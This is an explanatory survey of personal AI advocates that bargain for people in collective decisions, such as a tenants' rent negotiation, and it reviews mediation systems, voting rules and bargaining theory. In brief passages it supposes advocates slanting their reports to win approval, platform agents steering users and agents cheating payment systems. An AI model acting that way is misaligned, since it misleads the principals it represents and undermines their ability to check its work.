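# Personal AI advocates that negotiate for people in collective decisions

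## What a personal AI advocate is and where the idea came from

A personal AI advocate is an AI agent tailored to one person's views that speaks, bargains or votes for that person, called its principal, in a group decision. In the fullest version, every member of a group has an advocate. The advocates negotiate far faster than the members could, and each gives its principal a summary and a proposed compromise. Such systems became practical only with large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can argue a position in ordinary prose. Most of the direct evidence on these systems dates from 2025 and 2026.

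*Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, by Low and Duys, opens with a tenants' committee deciding on a rent increase in the absence of a tenant who will have to pay it. Suppose the building has forty flats and the landlord wants 8 per cent more rent for a new lift and better insulation. A retired woman on the fifth floor cannot get to the meetings, so she spends a quarter of an hour answering her AI advocate's questions instead. She needs the lift, cares little about the insulation, could manage about 4 per cent, and does not want the neighbours to know how tight her money is. The advocate writes a short statement of her position, which she checks, and then trades proposals with the other thirty-nine advocates. She gets back about a page covering what the other households wanted, what the advocate conceded in her name, and a draft deal, such as 4 per cent now for the lift, with the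 insulation put off for two years. She then accepts the deal, asks for changes or turns it down, a decision known as ratification.

The same committee could instead use an AI mediator, a system that serves the whole group. It would collect forty opinions and draft a common position without representing anyone in particular. The landlord could give a model the woman's letters and payment record and use it to predict how large a rent rise she would put up with. That would be a digital twin, a model built to predict what a given person would say or choose, whether or not the person has authorised it to act. It might predict her rather well, but it would not be her advocate, because she never sent it and cannot correct it.

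### Mediation and simulation

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe the advocate as drawing on two largely separate lines of research. One is mediation, in which people write down what they think and a machine looks for structure or agreement in it. The platform Pol.is, for instance, groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements, while other systems draft a text for the group to endorse. These systems can process thousands of contributions, but participants still have to read, write and come back when the discussion moves on, so turnout depends on how many people can spare the attention.

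Simulation is attractive because it needs no human participants. Its founding example, according to Low and colleagues, is a 2023 experiment in which Park and colleagues filled a small virtual town with AI characters and watched them interact. Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues propose using digital twins as a sandbox for deliberative democracy, to compare designs for citizens' forums that would be slow and costly to try on real citizens. Several start-ups sell predictions from twins of individuals and of whole populations. But the people simulated cannot see, approve or correct the statements a model generates on their behalf. Low and Duys argue that this objection applies even to an accurate twin, because a person may change her mind and has no way to update it.

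Low and colleagues' answer is AI-delegated deliberation, in which advocates (they call them "representatives") deliberate for people who can inspect and correct them. In principle, this combines the reach of simulation with the human check of mediation. But checking also takes attention, and a person who never looks at what her advocate did is little better off than someone simulated by a twin she has never heard of. Low and Duys, who built a public platform called Habermolt to try the idea, concede that getting people to return is at least as hard as representing them.

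### The Habermas Machine

The standard example of an AI mediator is the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The machine is named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

About five people take up a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each privately writes a paragraph of opinion. One language model drafts candidate group statements. A second model, the personalised reward model, uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best drafts. The participants then rank the selected drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques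 to produce revised statements, which the participants also rank. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

The Habermas Machine's reward model is in effect a small digital twin inside a mediator. It supplies a vote in each person's place, based on one paragraph. The system still counts as a mediator because the real people vote afterwards.

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. These mediators received some training and were promised a bonus for statements the others preferred. The others chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. That is a modest margin over people new to the job, and it applies only to first drafts, because the human mediators had no critique phase. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still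 endorsed them more strongly after the analysis allowed for length. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds summed up the opinions or in whether they included the minority view.

Across three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement, which drew on the critiques, to the first one between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. To test whether people simply liked whatever they saw last, Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which some revised statements came from a version of the machine that was not given the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher. Groups also finished less divided than they began, which did not happen when people exchanged views directly.

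In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with the 2024 study's, are hopeful but list many problems. The 2024 study used groups small enough that a human mediator can still compete. With a thousand people, the same procedure might produce short, bland statements, and it would be hard to check whether a statement accurately sums up 1,000 opinions. They suggest seating a thousand residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the clusters, so that anyone can inspect the steps. No one has properly tested this scheme yet.

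They also report that the reward model in the 2024 system, though small and dated, predicted people's rankings better than a large off-the-shelf language model did, because the team had trained it on human preference data for that task. This suggests that anyone building an advocate can't assume a generally capable model will predict one person's preferences well, although models have improved a great deal since and the comparison may not hold today. The procedure also assumes that people write what they sincerely think. The 2026 paper treats the machine's statements as nonbinding proposals that participants may approve or reject, and predicts that some of the most practical uses will be in places like school boards and neighbourhood associations.

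### Software representatives before language models

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) traces the idea of people sharing decisions with machines to the 1960s, when the psychologist Joseph Licklider suggested that people and computers together could handle collaborative decisions better than either alone. Proposals for software that would act politically on a citizen's behalf came later.

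*A role-based mobile-agent approach to support e-democracy* (Cabri, Ferrari and Leonardi, 2005) proposed building civic applications from mobile agents, programs that can move between computers to do a job, and having those agents play roles in political activities such as attending conventions and voting for a candidate. It was an engineering proposal, and it argued that this approach would make such applications easier for developers to write and change.

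Hilbert's *Digital Processes and Democratic Theory* (2007) sketched eight futures for democracy. He called the most futuristic one "deliberationware democracy". Software agents would feed every opinion that citizens voiced into one large system, which would have no values of its own. It would sort the arguments, show where people agreed and mediate the remaining contradictions. Hilbert hoped to find the common will this way without delegation or representation, so his agents are closer to messengers for the system than to advocates for citizens. He saw that the weak point was the design of the deliberationware, which would be decisive.

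César Hidalgo, then at the MIT Media Lab, came closest to the present idea in a TED talk in April 2018. Michelen (2018) reported it under the headline *MIT Media Lab Project Aims to Replace Politicians with Artificial Intelligence*, which was partly fair because Hidalgo had asked his audience what would happen if they tried to automate politicians. He argued that direct democracy would fail however good communication technology became, because people's attention is limited. The US House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills in a single Congress, far more than any citizen could study. In *Augmented Democracy*, a set of questions and answers published in 2019, Hidalgo denied that he wanted to replace existing democracies. He also cited Madrid, where residents could decide on about 30 million euros of public investment, but only a few proposals ever drew more than a few dozen votes.

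Hidalgo's remedy was a senate with one software representative for each citizen. People would train their own representatives on questionnaires, reading habits or social media activity, and would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace. The software would then predict how its owner would vote on each bill. Owners could let it vote automatically, have it ask before every decision or choose something in between, and they could correct its wrong predictions. Hidalgo called this software a digital twin. Because its owner sets it up to act and can overrule it, it is also an advocate, though one that does not negotiate. At first, the twins would vote on bills written by politicians. If 30 per cent of them supported a bill, 25 per cent rejected it and the rest abstained, someone would have to rewrite it.

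Nobody could seriously test the central claim of these proposals, that software can carry one person's opinions into a political decision, because software at the time could not handle language well enough. A representative has to read an opinion, a bill or a counter-offer in ordinary prose, work out what it means for one particular person and, in a negotiation, write a reply. *The Maturing Concept of E-Democracy* (Hilbert, 2009) reviewed the techniques then available: weighted voting, diagrams of arguments, and the Semantic Web, a plan to label web pages so that machines could process their meaning. These helped to organise what people had already written or chosen, but none could draft a compromise. A decade later, Hidalgo wrote that his Alexa could not understand a request for a song in Spanish and that the technology was "not yet ready" for competent twins. He guessed that the idea might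 look obvious to young adults in 30 or 40 years.

Language models allowed researchers to start testing the idea sooner. By 2024, Gudiño-Rosero, working with Hidalgo and Umberto Grandi, had fitted several models to the policy choices of Brazilian volunteers and checked the predictions against choices left out of the training data.

### Hopes, and what the evidence has to answer

Nearly all of these proposals share the hope that an advocate could take part in a hundred decisions that its principal would never find time for. Almost as common is the hope that advocates would make collective decisions faster. Tessler and colleagues open their 2026 paper with the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, which patients, doctors and advocates rewrote through public consultation. The reform was widely praised, but it took 20 years. Software presumably could not have saved all of that time, since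 some of the delay in any such reform has little to do with talking. An economic form of the same hope, associated with Ronald Coase, is that people who can bargain at almost no cost will strike deals that they now forgo.

Low and Duys mainly want advocates to represent people who would otherwise be left out because convening everyone would cost too much, such as the woman on the fifth floor. They don't want to replace people who already take part. Her case also illustrates how an advocate could use information that its principal would never share at a meeting. The Habermas Machine similarly hears from each participant in private, and Tessler and colleagues think that people may be more open about their true feelings as a result. The difficulty with an advocate is that the woman's secret is then held by a program that exchanges messages with thirty-nine others.

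Technical questions are harder to judge. Hidalgo admits that most people, including many elected politicians, do not know enough to decide complex policy well, and software can at least read the documents. The tenant would never open a surveyor's report on the lift, but her advocate could read it. The advocate would then have to guess what she would think if she had read the report, because an interview cannot record an opinion she has not formed.

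That difficulty is part of the most basic question about advocates, which is whether they represent their principals at all. This is usually called fidelity, meaning how closely an advocate's statements, votes or effects on the outcome match the person's own. An advocate can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, for example by describing the tenant's position perfectly and then trading away the lift.

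Representing each person faithfully would not be enough to make the bargaining fair. Tessler and colleagues warn that a model may misread people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English, which would tilt the outcome towards more articulate people. Some people might also exaggerate their demands to pull the compromise their way, or pay for a better negotiator than their neighbours can afford.

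The result may not bind anyone. Hidalgo wanted his trials to be unofficial and non-binding, and Low and Duys acknowledge that a program may know a person's preferences well and still have no authority to commit her to anything. In the block of flats, the landlord would still be free to ask for 8 per cent even if the forty advocates settled on 4 per cent and all forty tenants approved it on their phones.

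## How a delegated negotiation runs, from interview to report

The system asks the tenant questions for a quarter of an hour to find out what she wants (elicitation), then stores that in a form a model can use (encoding). The advocates negotiate, a rule turns their exchange into an outcome, and the tenant gets a one-page report that she can ratify or refuse. Designers have made different choices at each stage, and the early choices limit the later ones. For example, if nobody asks the tenant how much rent the lift is worth to her, her advocate will have to guess when someone offers a trade.

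### Finding out what the principal wants

A fixed survey is the cheapest method. Everyone answers the same questions, so the answers are easy to compare, but the designer has to know in advance what will matter. A survey about lifts and insulation would probably not ask whether a tenant minds her neighbours knowing about her finances. An adaptive interview can uncover such a concern because each question depends on the last answer.

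In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) combine a survey with an interview by an advocate, which they call a "pluralistic agent". Each participant first fills in a short survey about how important the topic is, how strong their opinion is and how they would divide a budget among four priorities. The advocate sees those answers and then sends exactly four messages: an opening question about how to distribute the money, two follow-up questions and a thank-you. The advocates interview everyone before the group discussion starts, which reduces the risk that the first opinion voiced there shapes the rest of the discussion.

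In the sample interview, about AI in biological research, the person wants strict accountability for developers. The advocate asks which measures would work, and then how to keep the paperwork from slowing down urgent medical research. The second question matters most for bargaining because it is about what the person might give up. The person replies that automated templates would remove the conflict, so the interview ends without establishing what the person would trade if the templates didn't work.

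Designers can also import what a person has already written, such as emails or social media posts, as Hidalgo suggested. This takes the principal almost no time, but few people have written about a topic as specific as their building's insulation. Low and colleagues found that opinions their advocates produced from a general memory of the user resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic, possibly because the model filled gaps in the memory with its own default responses.

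### Storing it

The simplest encoding is text in the prompt, the material a model reads before it responds. Anthis and colleagues use this method. The principal can read and correct this text, which can include conditions like "4 per cent, but only if the lift comes first". A persistent memory is also text, but the system keeps it between decisions, as Habermolt does. That spares the principal repeated interviews, though a mistake in the memory can affect every later decision. Low and colleagues want to divide the memory into separate entries so users can see which entry shaped which contribution.

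Fine-tuning instead changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, by training it on examples. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models on critiques that 1,828 people in the UK had written of draft group statements, then tested them on 462 other people. Because these 462 people were absent from the training data, the weights could not have stored their views. The models learned how people in general get from an opinion to a critique, and they still received each new person's opinion through the prompt. Training a separate model on one tenant would take far more of her writing than a short interview yields, and she could not read the weights to find and correct an error. Jarrett and colleagues intend their "digital representatives" for simulation and do not propose them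 as substitutes for people in real decisions, so the representatives are digital twins in the sense used here.

These methods record how strongly a person holds a view only if someone collects that information. A ranking gives only the order of a person's preferences. Jarrett and colleagues' data include a "position" score for how far each participant agreed with a proposal, which captures strength but not what the person would accept in exchange. A budget captures some trade-offs, since more money for one priority means less for another, but it records only the person's favourite split, not how much worse the next one would be.

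A bargaining advocate needs to know how much of one thing a person would give up for another. It should know, for instance, whether the woman would rather pay 4 per cent with a lift or 2 per cent without one. Text can record such comparisons, but nobody will answer questions about all of them, because five yes-or-no items already make 32 possible packages. The advocate has to infer most of the comparisons from a few answers.

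### How the advocates bargain

In the most cautious protocol, advocates send critiques to a mediator and never address one another. Jarrett and colleagues use the Habermas Machine's sequence of opinion, draft, critique and revised statement, with models replacing the humans only at the critique step. Participants do not see one another's opinions or critiques, which helps protect a secret like the tenant's. But Jarrett and colleagues observed that their mediator tended to disregard critiques that were very different from the rest. If just one household could not manage the stairs, the mediator might disregard its advocate's critique, even if the advocate argued the point well.

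Advocates answer each other in rounds of messages. In the design by Anthis and colleagues, each advocate sends one message per round, and a neutral agent redrafts the policy in response. Everyone gets the same number of turns, which rarely happens in meetings between people.

A delegated negotiation needs a rule for when to stop. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested a related procedure in 160 debates among agents that played stakeholder roles and did not represent actual people. When the moderator showed the agents a combined proposal, outright rejection fell to zero and at least two thirds agreed, but the agents never reached full consensus because each wanted a different change. A rule requiring two-thirds agreement instead of unanimity would therefore have ended every debate.

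Advocates can also write the drafts themselves. On Habermolt, they write competing drafts and rank all of them, so the platform doesn't need a neutral drafter, but it does need a voting rule to combine the rankings.

The protocol closest to ordinary politics would allow binding side deals. The fifth-floor tenant's advocate might promise to support a bicycle shed next year if a ground-floor household's advocate supports the lift now. Low and colleagues describe direct communication between agents as largely unexplored. To make such a promise binding, the system would have to enforce it, perhaps by casting the promised vote automatically, and both principals would have to authorize their advocates to make the deal. Anthis and colleagues withhold that authority by instructing advocates that they "cannot accept or reject proposals" for their principals, although advocates may say what they think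 a principal would accept. This protects the principal but gives the other side less reason to concede anything.

Delegated negotiations are fast enough to repeat. The human sessions that produced Jarrett and colleagues' data took an hour on average to cover three questions, while Anthis and colleagues ran nearly 6,000 deliberations among simulated people for a single experiment. A tenants' committee could run its negotiation 50 times, with different opening drafts and speaking orders, to see whether these arbitrary differences change the result.

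The drawback is that nobody can follow the negotiation as it happens. Forty advocates that each send three 100-word messages produce 12,000 words, which take most of an hour to read, several times longer than the tenant's interview. By the time she opens the transcript, her advocate may already have dropped the point she cared about most.

*BoardroomAI* (2026) takes the opposite approach. A person works with a team of specialist agents and can add, withdraw or challenge an item at any turn. The moderator asks for confirmation when the scope of an instruction or the authority behind it is unclear. With forty principals, each pause would keep thirty-nine others waiting. It might be more practical for each advocate to stop only at limits its principal has set in advance, such as any rise above 4 per cent.

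### Choosing one text by vote

Suppose nine of the households form a working group, and their advocates have narrowed the choice to three texts. Text A raises the rent by 4 per cent now for the lift and delays the insulation for two years. Text B raises the rent by the same amount but starts with the insulation and delays the lift for two years. Text C has no rent rise and no work. Four advocates rank the texts A, B, C. Three advocates represent households on the lower floors that object to paying for a lift, and they rank the texts B, C, A. The remaining two rank them C, A, B.

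Comparing the texts in pairs produces a Condorcet cycle. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so whichever text the group picks, a majority prefers another one. Counting only first places would select A with four votes, but somebody could add a near copy of A. If the four votes then split two and two, B would win with three. Advocates can write near copies with almost no effort, so this weakness matters more here than in an ordinary election.

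The Schulze method deals with both problems. Schulze (2018) proves in *The Schulze Method of Voting* that it has a property called independence of clones, which protects against the near-copy trick. He counts more than 200 organisations that use the method and lists the Habermas Machine and Habermolt among the systems that implement it.

The method looks at indirect victories as well as direct ones. A path is a chain of texts in which each is compared with the next, and a path is only as strong as its weakest link. With strength counted as the number of votes on the winning side, the strongest paths among the nine advocates are these:

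| From | To | Strongest path | Votes at each link | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A to B | 6 | 6 |
| B | A | B to C to A | 7, 5 | 5 |
| A | C | A to B to C | 6, 7 | 6 |
| C | A | C to A | 5 | 5 |
| B | C | B to C | 7 | 7 |
| C | B | C to A to B | 5, 6 | 5 |

One text ranks above another if its strongest path to the other is stronger than the strongest path back. A therefore ranks above both B and C by 6 to 5 and wins. B ranks above C by 7 to 5, so the full order is A, B, C. Measuring strength by margin of victory instead would give the same order. Schulze notes that when every voter ranks every option without ties, all measures of strength that respond properly to added support and opposition give the same result.

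In this case, the method overrides the narrowest of the three majorities, the five households that would rather have no rise than accept text A. It also does not measure how strongly anyone cares. If the two households that put C first could not afford any increase, their rankings would be the same.

### Budgets, slates and maps of disagreement

A group can negotiate how to divide a budget instead of agreeing on a text. Anthis and colleagues first had their agents draft policy statements, but the agents agreed so readily that every deliberation ended at the earliest possible round. They then had the agents divide a budget among four priorities, which made it harder to hide disagreement behind agreeable wording. With a budget, people can also measure how far each person's preferred split is from the result, but this format only suits questions about amounts.

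Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, aim for a slate, a short list of statements that represents the main bodies of opinion in proportion to their size. People write what they think in their own words, and a language model then answers two kinds of query. For a discriminative query, it predicts, as a number, how well a statement captures one person's view. For a generative query, it tries to write the statement that best satisfies a chosen number of people within a group. The model thus acts as a digital twin of each participant, but the twins do not bargain with one another.

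The slate must satisfy a condition called balanced justified representation. With *n* people and *k* statements, each statement is matched to about *n/k* people, so 100 people and five statements means 20 people per statement. The slate fails if, for some rating level, at least *n/k* people would all rate the same statement at or above that level but are each matched to a statement they rate below it.

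Fish and colleagues' procedure builds the slate one statement at a time. For 100 people and five statements, it looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, sets them aside and repeats this with the rest.

Suppose 20 people would all rate the same statement at least 7 out of 10. The procedure can't leave all of them with statements they rate below 7. In the first round that matches any of them, all 20 are still available, so the procedure could pick their common statement and satisfy 20 people to at least 7. It picks a statement that does at least as well for everyone matched in that round, so any group member matched then gets a statement they rate at least 7.

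The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, including ones no participant thought of, but it assumes that the model answers its queries perfectly. For the generative query, the model also has to process everyone's opinions at once, which becomes impractical for large groups. Fish and colleagues prove that random samples can replace the full set, but only if people's preferences have enough structure.

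In a trial on abortion policy, 100 US residents wrote their opinions, and the process produced five statements. A fresh sample of 100 people then judged the statements matched to them. Eighty-four said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but the participants were judging a description of their opinions, not a decision they would have to live with. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) developed a slate-building system called PROSE (Proportional Slate Engine).

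Proportionality guarantees a group a statement on the slate only if the group is large enough. With three statements for the nine households, each would represent three households, so the two that put text C first would be one household short of that guarantee.

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) maps disagreement without trying to settle it, and treats a failure to converge as a result worth reporting to policymakers. Its agents represent types of stakeholder, not individuals, so they are not personal advocates. The first module lists the stakeholders, and any it omits are left out of the rest of the process. In the debate that follows, each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an unanswered objection counts as conceded. The system records the debate as a graph of arguments, which shows any consensus and the disagreements that remain. Separate modules then assess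 the proposals against different sets of values, such as the UN Sustainable Development Goals.

Using all three of KITA AI's modes takes several minutes. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the output is neither a public consultation nor a decision procedure. *EJAI* (2026), a system for disputes over data centres, similarly gives two AI personas the same evidence, sets out their exchange in a matrix and leaves the judgment to the public. A map of the tenants' dispute would show that the lower floors object to paying for a lift at all, which a count of six to three would not.

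### The report and the principal's answer

Even when a group adopts a single text, a record of the dissent is useful because someone checking the result can see who refused and why. In *Narration-of-Thought*, 4 of 246 votes were rejections. All four came from agents playing either the people mainly affected or third parties, in debates where one side's amendment undermined another's interest. Among neighbours, it may be safer to record reasons without names, although in a group of nine a reason can be enough to identify a household.

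For the working group, the woman on the fifth floor, whose advocate was one of the four that ranked A first, might receive this:

> The group's provisional choice is text A. The rent goes up by 4 per cent now, the landlord replaces the lift, and the insulation waits two years. This was your first choice, and it stays within the rent you said you could manage. To get it, your advocate dropped your request for a promise of no second rise when the insulation work starts. The other three households that put the lift first also want insulation, and they would not support a text that ruled out paying for it. Your advocate told nobody what you can afford. The result is close, with five of the nine households preferring no rise to text A. You have until Sunday to accept, reject or change your instructions. You may want to consider the possible second rise before you answer.

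A tenant on the ground floor, whose advocate ranked B first and A last, might receive this:

> The group's provisional choice is text A, which you ranked last. You wanted "insulation first" or, failing that, "no rise". Text A beat "insulation first" by six households to three. "No rise" beat text A by five to four but lost to "insulation first" by seven to two. The group's voting rule disregards the narrowest of these majorities, which leaves text A undefeated. Your advocate won a fixed date for the insulation, two years from now. In exchange, it stopped asking for ground-floor flats to pay less towards the lift, because no other household supported that. Until Sunday, you can reject the deal, change your ranking or have your advocate ask for the lower lift payment again.

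Both reports give the vote counts, because a tenant who sees only the outcome can't tell a narrow result from a clear one, and an advocate could slant its report to win approval. But the ground-floor tenant can also use the counts to work out how to change the result. If he and the other two households that ranked B first moved C to the top, C would beat both A and B by 5 to 4 and win outright. All three would get their second choice instead of their last. To prevent this, a group could let people accept or reject the deal after the report but not change their rankings. However, someone whose advocate had ranked the texts wrongly could not then correct the mistake.

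The group also has to decide what happens when someone doesn't respond. Under default acceptance, no response counts as approval. Habermolt works similarly. An advocate's contribution stands unless the user changes it, and a weekly email highlights the contribution most likely to misrepresent the user. Only 8 of 91 users had ever revised an opinion, though the other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have checked.

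Explicit consent means nothing binds a principal until she says yes. This fits the rule that Anthis and colleagues gave their advocates, but it is slow and easily stalled. If each of the forty households in the building independently had a 90 per cent chance of replying in time, there would be only about a 1.5 per cent chance that all forty did. The committee could proceed once two thirds had agreed, but it would then impose the deal on some households that had never answered.

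A mixed rule might require an explicit yes only when a deal costs someone money or crosses a limit they have set, and let smaller matters pass by default. The interview would then have to ask people for their limits, but the four-message script that Anthis and colleagues used has no set question about them.

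## What bargaining theory predicts when everyone sends an advocate

The economic case for advocates starts from Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which argued that people who can bargain at no cost will settle the harms they do one another, whoever is legally liable. Suppose a man practises the drums every evening. Practising is worth £30 a month to him, and quiet is worth £50 a month to the woman living below. If the lease allows drumming, she can pay him £40 a month to stop, and both are better off. If the lease guarantees quiet, he would have to pay her at least £50 a month to keep drumming, which is more than it is worth to him. The drumming stops in both cases, and the lease affects only whether she pays him.

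Medema (2020) gives a logically true version of the Coase theorem. If agents are rational and transactions cost nothing, the result is efficient whoever held the rights at the start, so no further deal could help one person without hurting another. The result is the same for either starting point only under stronger assumptions, including that people always have enough money to offer what something is worth to them. If the woman below can spare only £10 a month, the drumming continues if the lease allows it and stops if the lease forbids it.

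### Pricing everyday harms

Most deals of this kind never happen because finding the other party, agreeing on terms and enforcing them costs more than the deal is worth. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025) argues that personal advocates could remove most of that cost. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, an advocate sets a price for diesel trucks to enter the street because its principal's child has asthma. A delivery company's agent compares that price with the cost of another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's advocates drop the price to zero or below.

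Krier treats an ugly new building in the same way. The developer's agent looks for the price at which every homeowner would agree, and the project goes ahead only if the developer will pay it. Ten thousand residents near a factory, who could never organise today, could form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price for accepting more pollution. To keep money from deciding everything, Krier proposes equal votes on community values such as neighbourhood character, although the ugly building is a question of neighbourhood character and he settles it by price. He leaves contract enforcement and catastrophic risks, such as engineered pathogens, to the state.

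Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more guarded in *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research. They agree that with agents, searching and haggling take very little effort. An agent could start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026 while keeping many other negotiations open. But people will want capable agents that know their preferences and act on them faithfully, and they expect such agents to be much harder to build for some markets than for others. For example, someone selling a home mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things.

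Even faithful agents can produce a bad result together. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right person. Sellers may make their prices harder to compare, one person may pose as many, and an agent supplied by a platform may steer its user towards whatever suits the platform. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether agents will create wealth or merely move it around. In the comments that the Cosmos Institute published under Krier's essay, one reader adds that some friction is useful because overcoming it shows what people want. For example, coming to a meeting in the rain shows that a tenant cares about the lift much more clearly than a message from her advocate does.

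Some conflicts would persist even if negotiating took no time or effort. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with machines and so shrink the demand for one another's products. It concludes that all of them could gain from restraint, but each still does better by automating, and none can check how far its rivals have gone. Easier negotiation would not let the firms enforce an agreement to hold back.

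### When one side has the better advocate

One objection is that people with better agents will win. Krier replies that costs will fall until the difference hardly matters, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. Until then, governments or charities could hand out vouchers for computing power or provide a basic agent, much as courts provide public defenders. He would offer generous subsidies for democratic and legal matters but none for parking disputes.

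The comparison with phones is weak, because my phone works just as well if my neighbour buys a better one, but in a negotiation over price, the stronger side's gain comes out of the weaker side's share. One commenter on the essay suspects that AI agents may differ in ability more than people do, and that a powerful agent could cheat whatever payment system is in place.

Shahidi and colleagues offer some support for each side. The best human negotiators are expensive partly because they are scarce, whereas software is easy to copy. However, if an agent bargains better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes. They expect the benefit of extra computing power to shrink eventually. A public agent would then protect poorer people fairly well if it reached the point where more computing power hardly helps. Experiments on bargaining over money have since measured how much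 people lose when a weaker model represents them.

Even if everyone had an equally capable advocate, some people would still bargain from a weaker position. Krier concedes that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute only because he needs cash now. Krier therefore treats the initial division of rights as a constitutional choice, which he would leave to existing law and democratic politics. That seems right, but it means much of the dispute about fairness has to be settled before any advocate starts work.

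### Splitting a sum, and lying about it

A standard prediction for a negotiation between two capable parties is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It describes each party's preferences with a utility function, a number for every outcome that also captures the party's attitude to risk. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the utilities of a deal, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what the parties get without one, the solution is the deal that maximises

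(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

Nash showed that his bargaining solution is the only rule that meets four conditions. It never selects an outcome when another would make every party better off. It treats identical parties identically. Its result does not depend on the units used to measure each party's utility, and removing an option it did not select leaves the result unchanged.

Suppose two tenants, Ana and Ben, have a refund to share and get nothing unless they agree. Call the refund 1, Ana's share *x* and Ben's share *y* = 1 − *x*. Ben's utility is *y*. Ana's is √*x*, so she is risk-averse. She would be as happy with a guaranteed quarter of the refund as with a 50% chance of getting all of it.

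If both report truthfully, the rule maximises √*x*(1 − *x*). Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − *x* = 2*x*, so Ana gets 1/3 and Ben gets 2/3. If Ana claims that her utility is also linear, the rule maximises *x*(1 − *x*) instead and gives her 1/2. Her true utility rises from about 0.58 to 0.71. Being honest leaves her worse off because the rule gives her less when she reports a fear of ending up with nothing.

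Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analysed this incentive. When two people divide a single good and may not claim to enjoy risk, each does best to claim to be risk-neutral, whatever the other does, and they get equal shares. Without that limit, a person could get a larger share by claiming to enjoy risk. If Ana claims a utility of *x*ᵃ and Ben claims *y*ᵇ, her share is *a*/(*a* + *b*), so claiming *x*² against Ben's honest *y* would give her 2/3. Advocates that bargain in ordinary prose have no such limit unless the designer imposes one.

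Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, extended the analysis to several goods and to a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's. He found that when parties can misreport, the outcomes they would get by trading from equal incomes can be equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its report alone. Lying therefore need not lead to chaos or an unfair result. But he proved only that such equilibria exist, and the parties may not reach one.

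With one refund to divide, Ana's lie only moves money from Ben to her. Lies can do more damage when there are several things to trade, which is also when bargaining helps most. A tenant who cares only about the lift might pretend to want the insulation too, so that she can get something in return for agreeing to delay it. If her neighbour cares only about the insulation and pretends to want the lift, their advocates may miss a deal that suits them both.

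To get honest figures from homeowners facing a developer, Krier proposes a "bargaining club" in which each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept and software turns these figures into a single offer. He argues that owners have no reason to exaggerate because everyone receives the same price, so exaggerating can stop the deal but cannot raise the payout. This is true only if no owner's figure affects the price. Suppose three owners have true minimums of £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000, and the developer would pay up to £150,000 in total. The lowest common price that all three would accept is £30,000 each. If the third owner claims a minimum of £45,000, that price rises to £45,000 each, the developer still accepts the total of £135,000, and she is £15,000 better off. Krier would also charge habitual exaggerators a percentage of the price they claim. That should discourage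 them, but it would also charge someone who honestly values her home far above the market price.

An advocate's training may not prepare it to handle all this, though its principal might expect it to. *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that developers usually train language models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and that none of these goals covers how to protect a bargaining position. If a seller asks how flexible the buyer is on price, a frank answer from the buyer's advocate helps the seller rather than the buyer.

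### Sending someone tougher than yourself

Ana can also gain, without lying about her utility, by sending an advocate that is more stubborn than she is. This is a form of strategic delegation. Suppose the refund is £100. A flexible advocate asks for half but will accept any positive amount, while a tough one refuses anything less than £70. The amounts below show Ana's share first, then Ben's.

| | Ben's advocate is flexible | Ben's advocate is tough |
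|---|---|---|
| **Ana's advocate is flexible** | £50, £50 | £30, £70 |
| **Ana's advocate is tough** | £70, £30 | £0, £0 |

If Ana bargained in person, Ben could hold out, knowing that she would rather take £30 than nothing. Holding out does not work against an advocate that she has instructed not to give way. But the instruction helps Ana only if Ben's side learns of it in time and believes that she cannot withdraw it. If both tenants give binding instructions before seeing what the other has done, they may get nothing.

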